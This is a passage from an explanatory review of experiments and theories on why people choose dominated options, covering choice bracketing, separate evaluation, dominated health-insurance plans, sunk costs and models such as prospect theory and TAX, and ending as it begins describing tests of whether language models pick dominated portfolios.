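The second problem produced an odd result. Its dominated combination gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even, and the better one gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. When people chose directly between the two, 29% still took the worse one. Narrow bracketing cannot be the reason, because there was only one decision to make. Carelessness is also a weak explanation, because the same format produced rates of only 6% and 3% in the other problems. Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation, but offered what they called a couple of bad ones, such as that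 the loss of $1,000 might look bigger next to a gain of only $100.

Two of the problems were also tested with the decisions on separate screens and other questions in between. The violation rate fell from 53% to 44% in one problem and rose from 36% to 43% in the other. Most people seem not to have combined the decisions even when they could see both at once. Education and mathematical skill made no significant difference to violation rates.

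Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated from the survey answers that people bracketed narrowly in about 89% of cases. They also estimated that a typical narrow bracketer could be led to give up about $183 in a single pair of decisions with outcomes between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500. Both figures come from a model in which everyone has the same attitude to risk.

### Measuring bracketing directly

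The share of people who choose A and D doesn't measure how many bracket narrowly, because narrow bracketers can also choose other pairs. In the London experiment with real stakes, 40% chose both gambles, B and D. Someone who likes risk would do that whether they bracket narrowly or broadly. Only the choice of A and D rules out broad bracketing, and no answer rules out narrow bracketing.

Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed experiments that could rule out either. They gave students in two Canadian laboratories five problems, some with one part and some with two, and paid them for the total from one problem picked at random. In one problem about risk, a roll of a die decided which investments paid:

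| | Pays on a roll of 1–3 | Pays on a roll of 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1: divide 10 tokens | $1 per token in A | $1.20 per token in B |
| Part 2: divide 16 tokens | $1 per token in C | $1 per token in D |

The most common answer was to put 4 tokens in A and 6 in B, then 8 each in C and D. This pays $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one. Someone who considered both parts together could have put all 10 tokens from the first part in B, then 12 in C and 4 in D. That pays the same $12 on a low roll but $16 on a high one. Because this statewise dominates the common answer, even a wish to avoid regret could not justify giving up the extra 80 cents on a high roll.

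Of the 99 people in this experiment, only 8 came within one token of avoiding a dominated total in both of the two-part problems. The failure rate was far higher than the 28% in London. Because people could divide the tokens in many ways, a failure to bracket broadly shows up for many more attitudes to risk than it does with two options.

Ellis and Freeman tested for narrow bracketing by using the same part in more than one problem. A narrow bracketer should divide the tokens the same way each time, whatever else the problem contains. Allowing for a shift of one token, 44 of the 99 subjects did so in every comparison. Someone answering at random would have a 0.4% chance of doing the same.

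In two further experiments, people divided money between strangers or bought imaginary fruit that they could exchange for cash at a known rate. Across the three experiments, 40–43% of people made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. Ellis and Freeman then matched each person to the closest model, adjusting for models loose enough to fit almost any answers. Narrow bracketing best described 74% of people, broad bracketing 13% and something in between 6%. The share of broad bracketers is close to Rabin and Weizsäcker's 11%, though Ellis and Freeman did not assume that everyone had the same preferences or that everyone who didn't bracket broadly bracketed narrowly.

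In the fruit experiment, narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less on average from the two-part problems than broad bracketers. Further online experiments tested whether people had failed to look at both parts. A prompt to "examine both parts" made more people look, but had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen enough to combine the parts but did not. Showing people all the information may therefore not be enough. In the original problem, however, adding up the outcomes for them almost eliminated the mistake.

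### Separate sessions and separate agents

The people in these experiments could have combined their decisions, but an organisation that divides its decisions among several people may make this impossible. Suppose a cautious manager takes the sure $240 in the first decision, and a bolder colleague in another department takes the gamble in the second. The firm ends up with the dominated combination, even though neither of them ignored anything they knew.

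*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) shows when a firm whose staff decide independently can avoid a dominated result. Everyone must value lotteries by the same rule, and that rule must be a CARA certainty equivalent or a weighted average of several. It is not enough for each person to use a CARA rule if the rules differ, because two people with different risk premiums for the same lottery can be led to a dominated combination, just as one person whose premium changes can.

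A firm could also tell everyone to maximise the average payout. This works for correlated risks too, but then nobody is guarding against losses the firm can't afford. The other solution is to have one person compare the combinations, which requires collecting all the options before anyone commits to one.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model that handles each task in a new session, because it has only the information in that session's prompt unless the software passes on a record of its other decisions. The model may then choose a dominated combination even if it would have added up the outcomes correctly when given both decisions together. Putting both decisions in one prompt would test whether the model combines them without being told to. A limited search found no published experiment that tested AI models for narrow bracketing this way.

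## Where else do people choose or prefer dominated options?

Researchers have also found people choosing dominated options in shops, health insurance, auctions and school admissions. Kourouxous and Bauer review this evidence and cover two kinds of dominance besides statewise and first-order stochastic dominance. *Absolute dominance* usually means that one option's worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best. *Second-order stochastic dominance* is much weaker and matters only to people who dislike risk. In this sense, a sure $50 dominates an even chance of $100 or nothing, but someone who enjoys risk can take the gamble without making a mistake.

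Buyers sometimes offer less for a gamble than for its worst prize, which violates even absolute dominance. For example, they may pay less for a voucher worth either $50 or $100 than for one worth exactly $50. Economists call this the uncertainty effect. Wording contributes to it, because buyers offer less when a description makes the deal sound riskier.

In many other cases, it is harder to tell whether the description caused the choice. The chooser may have lacked important information, stuck with an old choice out of habit, or thought a careful comparison was not worth the effort.

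### Judging options one at a time

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all in good condition. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces. Some students saw only one set and others saw both, and all wrote down the most they would pay.

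Hsee ran two similar studies with servings of ice cream. In the first, the larger serving only partly filled its cup, while the smaller one rose above the rim of a much smaller cup. In the second, the larger serving filled its cup exactly, and students saw life-size drawings without measurements. The table gives the average price students would pay.

| Options | Better option, seen alone | Worse option, seen alone | Better option, seen with the other | Worse option, seen with the other |
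|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 intact pieces and 9 broken ones, or 24 intact pieces | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |
| 8 oz in a 10 oz cup, or 7 oz in a 5 oz cup | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Larger serving in a full cup, or smaller serving in an overfilled cup | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |

In all three studies, students priced the worse option higher when they saw only one option, and the better option higher when they saw both. Hsee's explanation is that people who see an option alone rely on whatever is easy to judge, even if something else matters more. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see that a cup is not full. When the two servings are side by side, people can easily see which has more ice cream.

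People also rated a friend as more generous for giving a cheaper gift. Hsee asked 83 students how generous a friend had been, on a scale from 0 to 6. Students who imagined getting a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50 rated the friend 5.63 on average. Those who imagined getting a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500 rated the friend 5.00. Hsee argued that only the price should affect how generous the friend seems, even though a scarf may be more useful than a coat.

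Experience with a product does not always prevent the effect. Hsee expected it to be weaker among people who know what the product is worth, such as ice cream sellers, but List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, found it even among professional dealers in a real market for sports cards. He compared bids for a set of ten good cards with bids for the same ten cards plus three in poorer condition. People who saw only one set tended to bid more for the smaller one.

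A similar mistake occurs when people price gambles one at a time. Mellers, Weiss and Birnbaum (1992), in *Violations of Dominance in Pricing Judgments*, found that people often put a higher price on a gamble that might pay nothing than on a better gamble. Hsee cites an example from other work by Birnbaum, in which people valued a gamble paying $96 or nothing more highly than one paying $96 or $24. Paying people did not eliminate such violations, and in interviews afterwards they did not try to defend their prices. The violations were rare when people priced only a few gambles, probably because they could compare their answers.

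Adding a tiny loss can also make a gamble more attractive. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had one group rate a gamble with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and a 29 in 36 chance of winning nothing. Another group rated the same gamble, except that they would lose 5 cents if they didn't win. The second group found their gamble more attractive, although it is worth about 4 cents less on average. The usual explanation is that $9 is hard to judge by itself but looks large next to a loss of 5 cents.

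Hsee pointed out that such results are not, strictly speaking, violations of dominance. The students who offered $32.69 for the smaller dinnerware set had not turned down the larger one, because they did not know it existed. Students who saw only one set had nothing to compare it with, however careful they were, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the reversal. The wording did not cause it either, because each set had the same description whether students saw one or both.

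A customer who buys the overfilled cup will usually eat the ice cream without thinking about a larger serving elsewhere. Hsee therefore argued that separate judgments may better predict how satisfied a buyer will be, although comparing options side by side is better for finding the more valuable one.

### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

People choosing health insurance can compare their options, and their mistakes cost them money. Many American employers let employees choose between plans that differ mainly in their *premium*, the fixed price of the insurance, and their *deductible*, the amount an employee must pay for medical care in a year before the plan starts to pay. A lower deductible usually comes with a higher premium. If the extra premium is larger than the difference between the deductibles, the plan with the lower deductible costs more no matter how ill the employee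 gets.

Suppose one plan has a $500 deductible and a $2,400 annual premium, and another has a $1,000 deductible and a $1,600 annual premium. They cover the same care, and each pays all costs above its deductible.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with the $500 deductible | Total cost with the $1,000 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,400 | $1,600 |
| $500 | $2,900 | $2,100 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,900 | $2,600 |

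The plan with the higher deductible saves at least $300 in every case, so it statewise dominates the other. An employee can't defend the more expensive plan by saying that she expects to be ill or dislikes risk.

In 2017 the economists Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor published a study of 23,894 employees choosing health plans at an American firm. For nearly every plan with a lower deductible, the firm also offered an otherwise identical plan with a higher deductible that was financially better. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and they overspent by the equivalent of 24% of their premiums. Employees with low incomes were more likely to choose a dominated plan. Most employees did not switch to a more efficient plan the following year.

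The economists tested several explanations by asking people to make hypothetical choices between plans. They concluded that people chose dominated plans mainly because they did not understand health insurance well enough. The size and complexity of the firm's menu were not the main causes, and neither was an informed dislike of high deductibles. This limits what an employer can achieve by shortening or tidying the menu, because to see which plan is better, an employee still has to know what a deductible is and that she should add it to the premium.

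Inertia can explain why someone keeps a dominated plan, but not why she first chose it. She may also have a good reason to prefer a low deductible that doesn't show up in yearly totals. Premiums are usually taken from each pay cheque, while a medical bill can arrive all at once, so someone without savings might pay more over the year to avoid a sudden bill of $1,000. The plan with the higher deductible doesn't dominate for her, because the timing of payments matters as well as the total.

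Dominated health-insurance plans are common. In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) compared high-deductible and low-deductible plans across many firms. They estimated that the high-deductible plan was financially better at roughly half of the firms for a wide range of medical needs. Employees who chose it could typically expect to save over $500 a year. At 65% of the firms, the high-deductible plan also had the lower maximum cost for the year, so the low-deductible plan gave employees less protection against large bills.

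Employers can create dominated health plans unintentionally. People who expect high medical bills tend to prefer low deductibles, which raises the average cost of those plans. Liu and Sydnor's evidence suggests that dominated plans can arise when employers pass this difference in average cost on to their staff.

Employees who choose dominated health plans may also make mistakes when saving for retirement. Some employers match employees' contributions to their retirement accounts, but many people contribute too little to receive the full match. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses records from 2014 to 2017 and a survey of staff at a large public university to examine how this mistake is linked to choosing a dominated health plan. A link would suggest that the wording of the insurance menu does not fully explain why people choose dominated plans, since that wording cannot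 affect retirement saving. A lack of financial knowledge or attention could affect both.

### Paying a fee before placing a bet

A *sunk cost* is money that a person has already spent, or must spend whatever she chooses. It should not affect which of the remaining options she prefers. *Why choose wisely if you have already paid?* (Jessup et al., 2018) tested whether sunk costs make people more likely to choose a dominated option.

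In one set of experiments, people bet on a roulette wheel with three colours, one covering 40% of the wheel and the other two 30% each. The prize was the same for every colour, so betting on the largest one stochastically dominated the other bets. The experimenters told everyone that a colour's share of the wheel was its chance of winning, and that earlier spins did not affect later ones.

The first study had 40 participants, who each placed 192 bets. Nine bet for free and won €0.50 when they picked the right colour. The other 31 paid €0.50 before each spin and won €2 when they were right. The free group chose a dominated colour 18% of the time, and the paying group did so 36% of the time. But the free group was very small, and the two groups also differed in how much they could expect to earn.

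The second study corrected these problems. The experimenters randomly assigned 77 people to play 240 spins each, with or without a fee, and adjusted the prizes so that both groups had the same expected earnings after the fee. They also held constant a standard measure of how easy the options are to tell apart, the difference between their average payoffs divided by the spread of those payoffs. The people who paid still chose dominated colours significantly more often. In both groups, people chose dominated colours more often when the expected earnings were low, perhaps because they took less care when there was less to gain.

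Jessup and colleagues suggest that people who have paid to play start to see winning as the normal result. Anything less would then feel like a loss, and the colours would seem closer in value than they do to someone playing for free. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing how well several theories fit the choices.

An opaque description or a lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause, because people could see the areas and knew what they meant. Inattention is more plausible. People had only a second and a half to choose a colour, and some may have become bored or tried to guess which colour was due next. But both groups played under the same conditions, so inattention explains the difference between them only if the fee made people less attentive. The players who paid had to, and the effect might differ for people who choose to pay.

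The fee changed what people could win or lose, so it was more than a different description of the same bet. To test for framing, an experimenter could offer two groups the same bet, telling one group that they will pay €0.50 for a chance to win €2 and the other that they will either gain €1.50 or lose €0.50.

### When the better option sometimes pays less

The roulette wheel could also encourage mistakes because only one colour wins each spin, so the largest colour often loses while another wins. Diederich and Busemeyer (1999) studied this kind of conflict directly in *Conflict and the Stochastic-Dominance Principle of Decision Making*.

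Suppose a coin toss decides what two options pay. The better one pays $11 on heads and $1 on tails. The worse one offers an even chance of $10 or nothing, but it can match these amounts to the coin in two ways:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Better option | $11 | $1 |
| Worse option, positively correlated | $10 | $0 |
| Worse option, negatively correlated | $0 | $10 |

With a positive correlation, both options pay more on heads than on tails, and the better one always pays $1 more than the worse one. With a negative correlation, the worse option pays $9 more than the better one on tails, so the better one dominates it stochastically but not statewise.

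Diederich and Busemeyer found no violations of dominance when the payoffs were positively correlated, and frequent violations when they were negatively correlated. But according to Jessup and colleagues, even the most popular dominated option attracted only 10% of choices in the version where each person saw only one kind of payoff, far below the roughly 70% that Birnbaum and Navarrete found with gambles that hid the dominance.

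Diederich and Busemeyer explain the result with a theory in which people shift their attention between the possible events and build up a preference as they go. In the coin example with a positive correlation, the better option looks better whichever side of the coin a person thinks about. With a negative correlation, thinking about heads favours the better option by $11, and thinking about tails favours the worse one by $9. Someone who thinks about tails more often may settle on the worse option. In a simplified version of the theory, a person thinks about heads or tails at random ten times and adds up the differences. She would pick the worse option 38% of the time.

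Limited attention could therefore produce these choices without any misleading wording or lack of knowledge. But a wish to avoid regret could also explain them, since the worse option can pay more only when the correlation is negative. The attention theory also predicts how long people take to decide, which Diederich and Busemeyer measured, so their decision times provide a further test of it.

The two versions of the coin example attach different payoffs to the same side of the coin, so they are not equivalent descriptions of one choice. A person can choose differently in them without violating invariance. Theories in which an option's value depends only on its own payoffs and probabilities still cannot explain why the person's choice would differ, because each option's payoffs and probabilities are the same in both versions.

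## Which theories of choice predict these mistakes?

A theory of dominated choices has to explain why most people prefer G− to G+ in coalesced form but G+ to G− in split form. These are the two gambles again:

| | Coalesced form | Split form |
|---|---|---|
| G+ | 90% $96, 5% $14, 5% $12 | 85% $96, 5% $96, 5% $14, 5% $12 |
| G− | 85% $96, 5% $90, 10% $12 | 85% $96, 5% $90, 5% $12, 5% $12 |

### Why cumulative prospect theory rules out the mistake

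Expected utility theory weights each prize by its probability, so a 90% chance of $96 counts as much as an 85% chance of $96 plus a 5% chance of $96. G+ therefore has the higher expected utility in both forms for anyone who prefers more money to less.

Cumulative prospect theory replaces the probabilities with *decision weights*, which can exaggerate small chances. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, adopted a way of calculating these weights that preserves dominance. For a gamble without losses, it works like this:

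1. Rank the prizes from best to worst.
2. Use a function W to convert the chance of getting at least a given amount into a number between 0 and 1. W can rise unevenly, but a higher chance always gives a higher number.
3. Find each prize's weight by taking W for the chance of that prize or better, and subtracting W for the chance of something better.
4. Multiply each prize's value by its weight and add up the results.

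With the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their data, W(85%) is 0.654, W(90%) is 0.712 and W(95%) is 0.793. In the coalesced form of G+, the $96 prize has a weight of 0.712. In the split form, the 85% branch has a weight of 0.654 and the 5% branch has a weight of 0.712 − 0.654 = 0.058, which again add up to 0.712. Splitting a branch never changes a gamble's value, whatever the shape of the curve, because W(85%) is added once and subtracted once.

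A similar rearrangement shows why G+ must have the higher value. Both gambles pay at least $12, so we can start with u(12), where u(x) is the value of x dollars. For each higher amount, we then add its extra value over the next lower amount, multiplied by W(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that higher amount.

- G+ = u(12) + [u(14) − u(12)] × W(95%) + [u(90) − u(14)] × W(90%) + [u(96) − u(90)] × W(90%)
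- G− = u(12) + [u(14) − u(12)] × W(90%) + [u(90) − u(14)] × W(90%) + [u(96) − u(90)] × W(85%)

G+ has the higher W in the first and last steps and the same W in the middle one. Using Tversky and Kahneman's curves, Birnbaum and Navarrete calculated that G+ is worth a sure $70.27 and G− a sure $69.73. Many people might choose almost at random when the difference is this small, but that would not explain why about 70% chose G−.

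Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that their new theory, cumulative prospect theory, could no longer explain dominated choices of the kind they had reported in 1986. The theory rules out such choices only within a single decision, so someone who follows it and brackets narrowly, considering each decision separately, can still end up with a dominated combination.

### How original prospect theory allows it

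The original 1979 version of prospect theory weights each branch by that branch's own probability. It overweights small probabilities, so two small branches can have a greater total weight than a single branch with their combined probability. In Tversky and Kahneman's marble problem, separate 1% and 6% chances of winning $45 have a greater total weight than a single 7% chance, and merging them made the better lottery less attractive.

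In 1982, the economist Mark Machina objected that a theory with this property was unacceptable as a description of behaviour because it predicted that people would violate stochastic dominance. Tversky and Kahneman replied that people do violate it.

The original theory also has an editing phase, in which people simplify the options before valuing them. They may merge branches that have the same prize, cancel anything the options share, and reject an option if they notice that another dominates it. Tversky and Kahneman compared noticing dominance to seeing through the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make the shorter of two lines look longer. Drawing a rectangular frame around the lines lets the viewer work out which is longer without relying on how they look. Splitting the branches helps people notice dominance in a similar way.

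The theory can produce the right pattern for G+ and G− even if nobody notices the dominance. If we skip the editing and apply the 1992 curves to each branch separately, G+ is worth $70.0 and G− $75.3 in coalesced form, and $77.7 and $76.7 in split form. But this result also depends on people not merging the two $96 branches or the two $12 branches, which would turn the split form back into the coalesced one.

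### Birnbaum's model in numbers

Birnbaum's *transfer of attention exchange* (TAX) model makes a gamble's value a weighted average of its prizes. Each branch has its own weight, and some of the weight moves from branches with better prizes to branches with worse ones, as if the chooser were worried about doing badly. Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008), in *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, used a simple version with settings from earlier work:

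1. Count each prize at its value in dollars.
2. Give a branch with probability p a weight of p^0.7.
3. If the gamble has n branches, move 1/(n + 1) of each branch's original weight to every branch ranked below it.
4. Multiply each prize by its branch's final weight, add up the results, and divide by the total weight.

G+ and G− have three branches each in coalesced form, so a quarter of each branch's original weight moves to every lower-paying branch. The $96 branch of G+ starts with a weight of 0.929, of which 0.232 moves to the $14 branch and 0.232 to the $12 branch. The $14 branch starts with 0.123, and a quarter of that moves to the $12 branch.

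| Gamble and branch | Original weight | Final weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G+: 90% chance of $96 | 0.929 | 0.464 | 39.5% |
| G+: 5% chance of $14 | 0.123 | 0.324 | 27.6% |
| G+: 5% chance of $12 | 0.123 | 0.386 | 32.8% |
| G−: 85% chance of $96 | 0.892 | 0.446 | 36.7% |
| G−: 5% chance of $90 | 0.123 | 0.315 | 25.9% |
| G−: 10% chance of $12 | 0.200 | 0.453 | 37.3% |

The middle prize has only a 5% chance in either gamble but gets more than a quarter of the weight. This prize is $90 in G− and $14 in G+, so G− is valued at $63.1 and G+ at only $45.8.

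In split form, a fifth of each branch's weight shifts to each lower branch. Both gambles have the same probabilities in the same order, so they also have the same weights (28.3%, 20.0%, 23.9% and 27.8%). Only the prizes differ. G+ gains $1.20 because its second branch pays $96 instead of $90, and $0.48 because its third pays $14 instead of $12. Its value is $53.1, compared with $51.4 for G−.

The table compares the four theories. For expected utility theory, it uses the average payout.

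| Theory | G+, coalesced | G−, coalesced | G+, split | G−, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $87.7 | $87.3 | $87.7 | $87.3 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | $70.3 | $69.7 | $70.3 | $69.7 |
| Original prospect theory, no editing | $70.0 | $75.3 | $77.7 | $76.7 |
| TAX | $45.8 | $63.1 | $53.1 | $51.4 |

The order of the TAX values is more trustworthy than their size. In Birnbaum and Navarrete's experiment, people offered $9.40 on average to get this G− instead of G+, much less than the $17 difference in the table. The prediction Birnbaum published before the experiment came from an older model of his, which also shifts weight according to rank. He and his colleagues turned to TAX after other experiments contradicted the older model.

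### Choices that separate the theories

Original prospect theory and TAX both fit the choices between G+ and G−, so only other gambles can distinguish them. Birnbaum and his two co-authors ran such tests in 2008 to settle a disagreement. The co-authors had designed two new displays, one with bar charts and one listing every ticket in vertical columns. They were confident that these displays would bring people's choices into line with prospect theory. But 72% of people chose G− with the bar charts and 81% with the columns. These rates fell to 16% and 12% in split form.

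The 408 students who saw the columns also made this choice, in which neither option dominates:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | Chose riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalesced form | 80% $98, 20% $40 | 90% $98, 10% $2 | 11% |
| Split form | 80% $98, 10% $40, 10% $40 | 80% $98, 10% $98, 10% $2 | 55% |

Splitting the branches changed what most people chose, even though neither gamble dominated the other. This counts against cumulative prospect theory, and against the idea that people routinely merge branches with the same prize. TAX predicted the change. Its values are $68.0 for the safer gamble and $54.7 for the riskier one when the branches are coalesced, but $59.8 and $62.6 when they are split.

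Prospect theory could still explain the result if people did not merge branches, but a second test counts against that version. In the bar-chart study, Birnbaum and colleagues asked students to choose between two gambles. The safer one offered a 10% chance of $44 and a 10% chance of $40, and the riskier one offered a 10% chance of $98 and a 10% chance of $10. Both paid the same amount the remaining 80% of the time. Among students who read the gambles as text instead of bar charts, 51% chose the riskier one when that amount was $2, and 74% did when it was $110.

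Under original prospect theory without editing, the shared branch should make no difference, because it adds the same value to both gambles. Cancelling the branch would give the same result. Cumulative prospect theory, with its usual probability-weighting curve, predicts a shift in the opposite direction from the one observed. TAX correctly predicted the direction, but it also predicted that most people would choose the safer gamble when the shared prize was $2, and they did not.

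Simple rules of thumb predict these choices less well. The *priority heuristic*, for example, predicts nearly the opposite of what people do. Under this rule, people compare gambles on one feature at a time and stop at the first big enough difference. They start with the lowest prize and its probability, then turn to the highest prize and its probability. In coalesced form, G+ and G− differ enough only on the probability of the highest prize, which is 90% for G+ and 85% for G−, so the heuristic predicts that people will choose G+. In split form, the gambles are equal on all four features, so it predicts that people will guess.

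Another possible rule is to pick the gamble with more good prizes, since G− has two and G+ has one. *A Comparison of Five Models that Predict Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance* (Birnbaum, 2005) reports seven studies with 1,802 people, which showed that the violation rate also depends on the probabilities. A rule based only on prizes can't explain that, but TAX takes the probabilities into account. If G−'s chance of $12 rises from 10% to 50% and its chance of $96 falls to 45%, its TAX value drops from $63.1 to $44.3, just below G+'s.

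The case for TAX is therefore strong for choices in which people read a list of prizes and chances. However, TAX describes how people seem to distribute weight but doesn't explain why. It also values each gamble separately, so it cannot explain why people take dominated options more often when the two options pay off in different states.

### Salience

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer introduced salience theory in 2012. In this theory, the value of a gamble depends on the alternative. The chooser compares the two payoffs in each state of the world and gives more weight to the states where they contrast most. The $10 difference between $10 and $20 stands out more than the $10 difference between $90 and $100.

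Suppose three states are equally likely, and the two options pay as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better option | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Worse option | $39 | $9 | $19 |
| Difference divided by sum | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The better option stochastically dominates the other, because its payoffs of $10, $20 and $40 beat the other's $9, $19 and $39. But the contrast is greatest in state 1, where the worse option pays $29 more. If each step down the ranking of states by contrast multiplies a state's weight by 0.7, the better option's advantages of $11 and $21 in the other states count for only $18 together. That is less than $29, so the chooser takes the worse option. If we rearranged the payoffs so that the better option paid $1 more in every state, she would take the better one.

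Unlike TAX and both versions of prospect theory, salience theory predicts that choices depend on how the payoffs line up. The payoff-correlation experiment broadly supports salience theory, but regret and wandering attention would also make choices depend on this alignment.

However, salience theory does not explain the choice of G−. If the player draws a ticket from one gamble only, we can treat the two draws as independent. There is then a 9% chance that G+ would pay $96 and G− $12, and a 9% chance that G+ would pay $12 or $14 and G− $90 or $96. The contrast in the first case is at least as large as any in the second, so the theory favours G+. Splitting branches does not change this, because it leaves the payoffs and their chances unchanged.

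A looser version of the theory, in which people compare the gambles line by line, explains the mistakes better. In coalesced form, they see $96 against $96, $14 against $90, and $12 against $12. Only the middle amounts differ, and they favour G−. In split form, every difference favours G+. But this explanation departs from the theory, which compares outcomes by state of the world rather than by line on the page.

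There is also broader evidence that people pay attention to striking differences. Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, fitted a mixture of twelve simple rules to thousands of choices between lotteries. Two rules representing inattention accounted for about half the total weight. Among the other rules, comparing salient payoffs, avoiding regret and comparing the most likely outcomes had the most weight. People relied more on salience and less on regret when the trade-offs were more complex. These results concern choices between lotteries in general, so they do not resolve the problem with the prediction for G+ and G−.

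### Imagining a few outcomes

In *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of Violation of Stochastic Dominance*, Xia, Nobandegani and colleagues (2022) ask whether dominated choices could result from making good use of limited mental resources. In their model, a person judges a gamble by imagining a few possible outcomes instead of calculating its value. She is more likely to imagine high-stakes outcomes, and then partly corrects for this bias. This is an efficient way to estimate an average from a small sample.

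Xia and colleagues assumed that people imagine between one and ten outcomes, and that half of people first edit the gambles by setting aside the lowest prize, $12, as a sure gain and dropping its branch. This removes the only bad prize from G−, leaving $96 and $90. G+ still has its $14 branch, so G− now looks better.

Editing seems to be essential to explaining why most people choose G−. The outcomes that favour G+ are as likely as the large ones that favour G−, and the amounts at stake in them are slightly larger. A person who imagined a few outcomes without editing would therefore choose almost at random, leaning slightly towards G+, so the majority for G− has to come from people who edit.

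The model's predictions correlated with the violation rates in Birnbaum's 2005 studies, at 0.95 for one series of gambles and between 0.77 and 0.83 for three others. But the model underestimated the rates in three tests with more complicated gambles, predicting 55% to 58% when the actual rates were 63% to 67%.

Xia and colleagues did not simulate any pairs in split form or compare their model with TAX. The model's sampling step uses only the total probability of each outcome, so splitting a branch cannot affect it. Any effect of splitting would have to come from the editing step, for instance if people dropped only one of the two $12 branches in G−.

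Unlike the other theories, this model predicts that choices should depend on how much time people have, because time limits how many outcomes they can imagine. More time should help people who keep all the branches in mind, but not those who have already dropped the bad branch of G−, since imagining more outcomes would only make them surer of the wrong answer.

### Is complexity the cause?

People may make these mistakes because they find it hard to combine several numbers into one value, and risk may have little to do with it. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this idea with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. The set was offered either as a lottery, which paid the contents of one box picked at random, or as a "mirror", which paid the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50. Anyone who took a sure $20 over the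 mirror chose a dominated option.

People undervalued mirrors like this one, and overvalued mirrors in which only a few boxes contained money. They made the same errors with lotteries, to about the same degree. Those who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to make larger errors with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake caused by complexity. He found similar results with university students who had more training and played for more money.

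The psychologist Uri Simonsohn and three co-authors disputed this conclusion. They reanalyzed the data and attributed the similar results for lotteries and mirrors to the 75% of participants who had made errors on questions about the instructions. These participants also violated stochastic dominance five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly.

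The critics relied on medians, and Oprea objected that a small change in the data could overturn their result and that the medians represented the overall pattern poorly. *“Complexity” 2* (Simonsohn, 2025) defends the use of medians in detail. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea added that he had not proposed replacing prospect theory with complexity. He regards prospect theory as a description of what people do, and his experiment as evidence about why they do it. The dispute leaves it uncertain how much of the pattern in his data comes from complexity and how much from misunderstood instructions.

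How often people choose G− must depend on how hard it is to compare the two gambles. Complexity measured by the number of branches does not explain the choice, because people make far fewer mistakes with the split form, which has eight branches in total, than with the coalesced form, which has six. Misunderstood instructions are not a good explanation either, because the same people usually choose correctly in split form.

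Mirrors of G+ and G− would be a direct test. They would pay $87.70 and $87.30 for certain, so risk could not affect the choice. If most people still chose the mirror of G− in coalesced form but not in split form, the mistake would come from how they combine numbers. TAX might then describe well how people average any list of amounts, even when no chance is involved.

### Can one theory be both a standard and a description?

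TAX fits Tversky and Kahneman's conclusion that no theory of choice can be both, since it succeeds as a description only by violating invariance.

The best reply is to apply the standard to people's methods of choosing, not to each choice. Comparing every pair of gambles thoroughly takes time and effort. Pairs like G+ and G− are very rare among randomly generated gambles, and choosing the wrong one costs only 40 cents on average. A quick method that fails on such pairs could still be the best one for a person with limited time. Xia and colleagues suggest that dominated choices might have a rational basis of this kind. Oprea also accepts that a mistake can be optimal once we count the effort of processing the information.

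This reply doesn't refute Tversky and Kahneman, because G− is still the worse gamble and a person who chooses it still fails to get what she wants. At most, the reply shows that avoiding such failures might take more effort than it is worth. To establish even that, a theory would have to show that people's actual methods are among the best available to them. Xia and colleagues have not yet shown this for the editing step and leave the question to future work.

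The defence also depends on the stakes. It is plausible for someone who loses 40 cents on an unusual pair of gambles, but less so for an employee who loses hundreds of dollars a year on a dominated health plan. She could have avoided the loss with a few minutes of arithmetic, if she had known which numbers to add.

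## Do AI models choose dominated gambles and portfolios?

AI models nearly always choose the better option when the options are easy to compare. Researchers know much less about how models handle choices where the better option is hard to spot, which is where most people go wrong.

### Twelve models and two portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected (average) return and its standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. For example, A might have an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%, while B might have 5% and 30%. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning first.

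Seven of the models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them), so Buchanan and Foster could read the probability of each letter directly. The other five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the probabilities by asking each dominance question 20 times.

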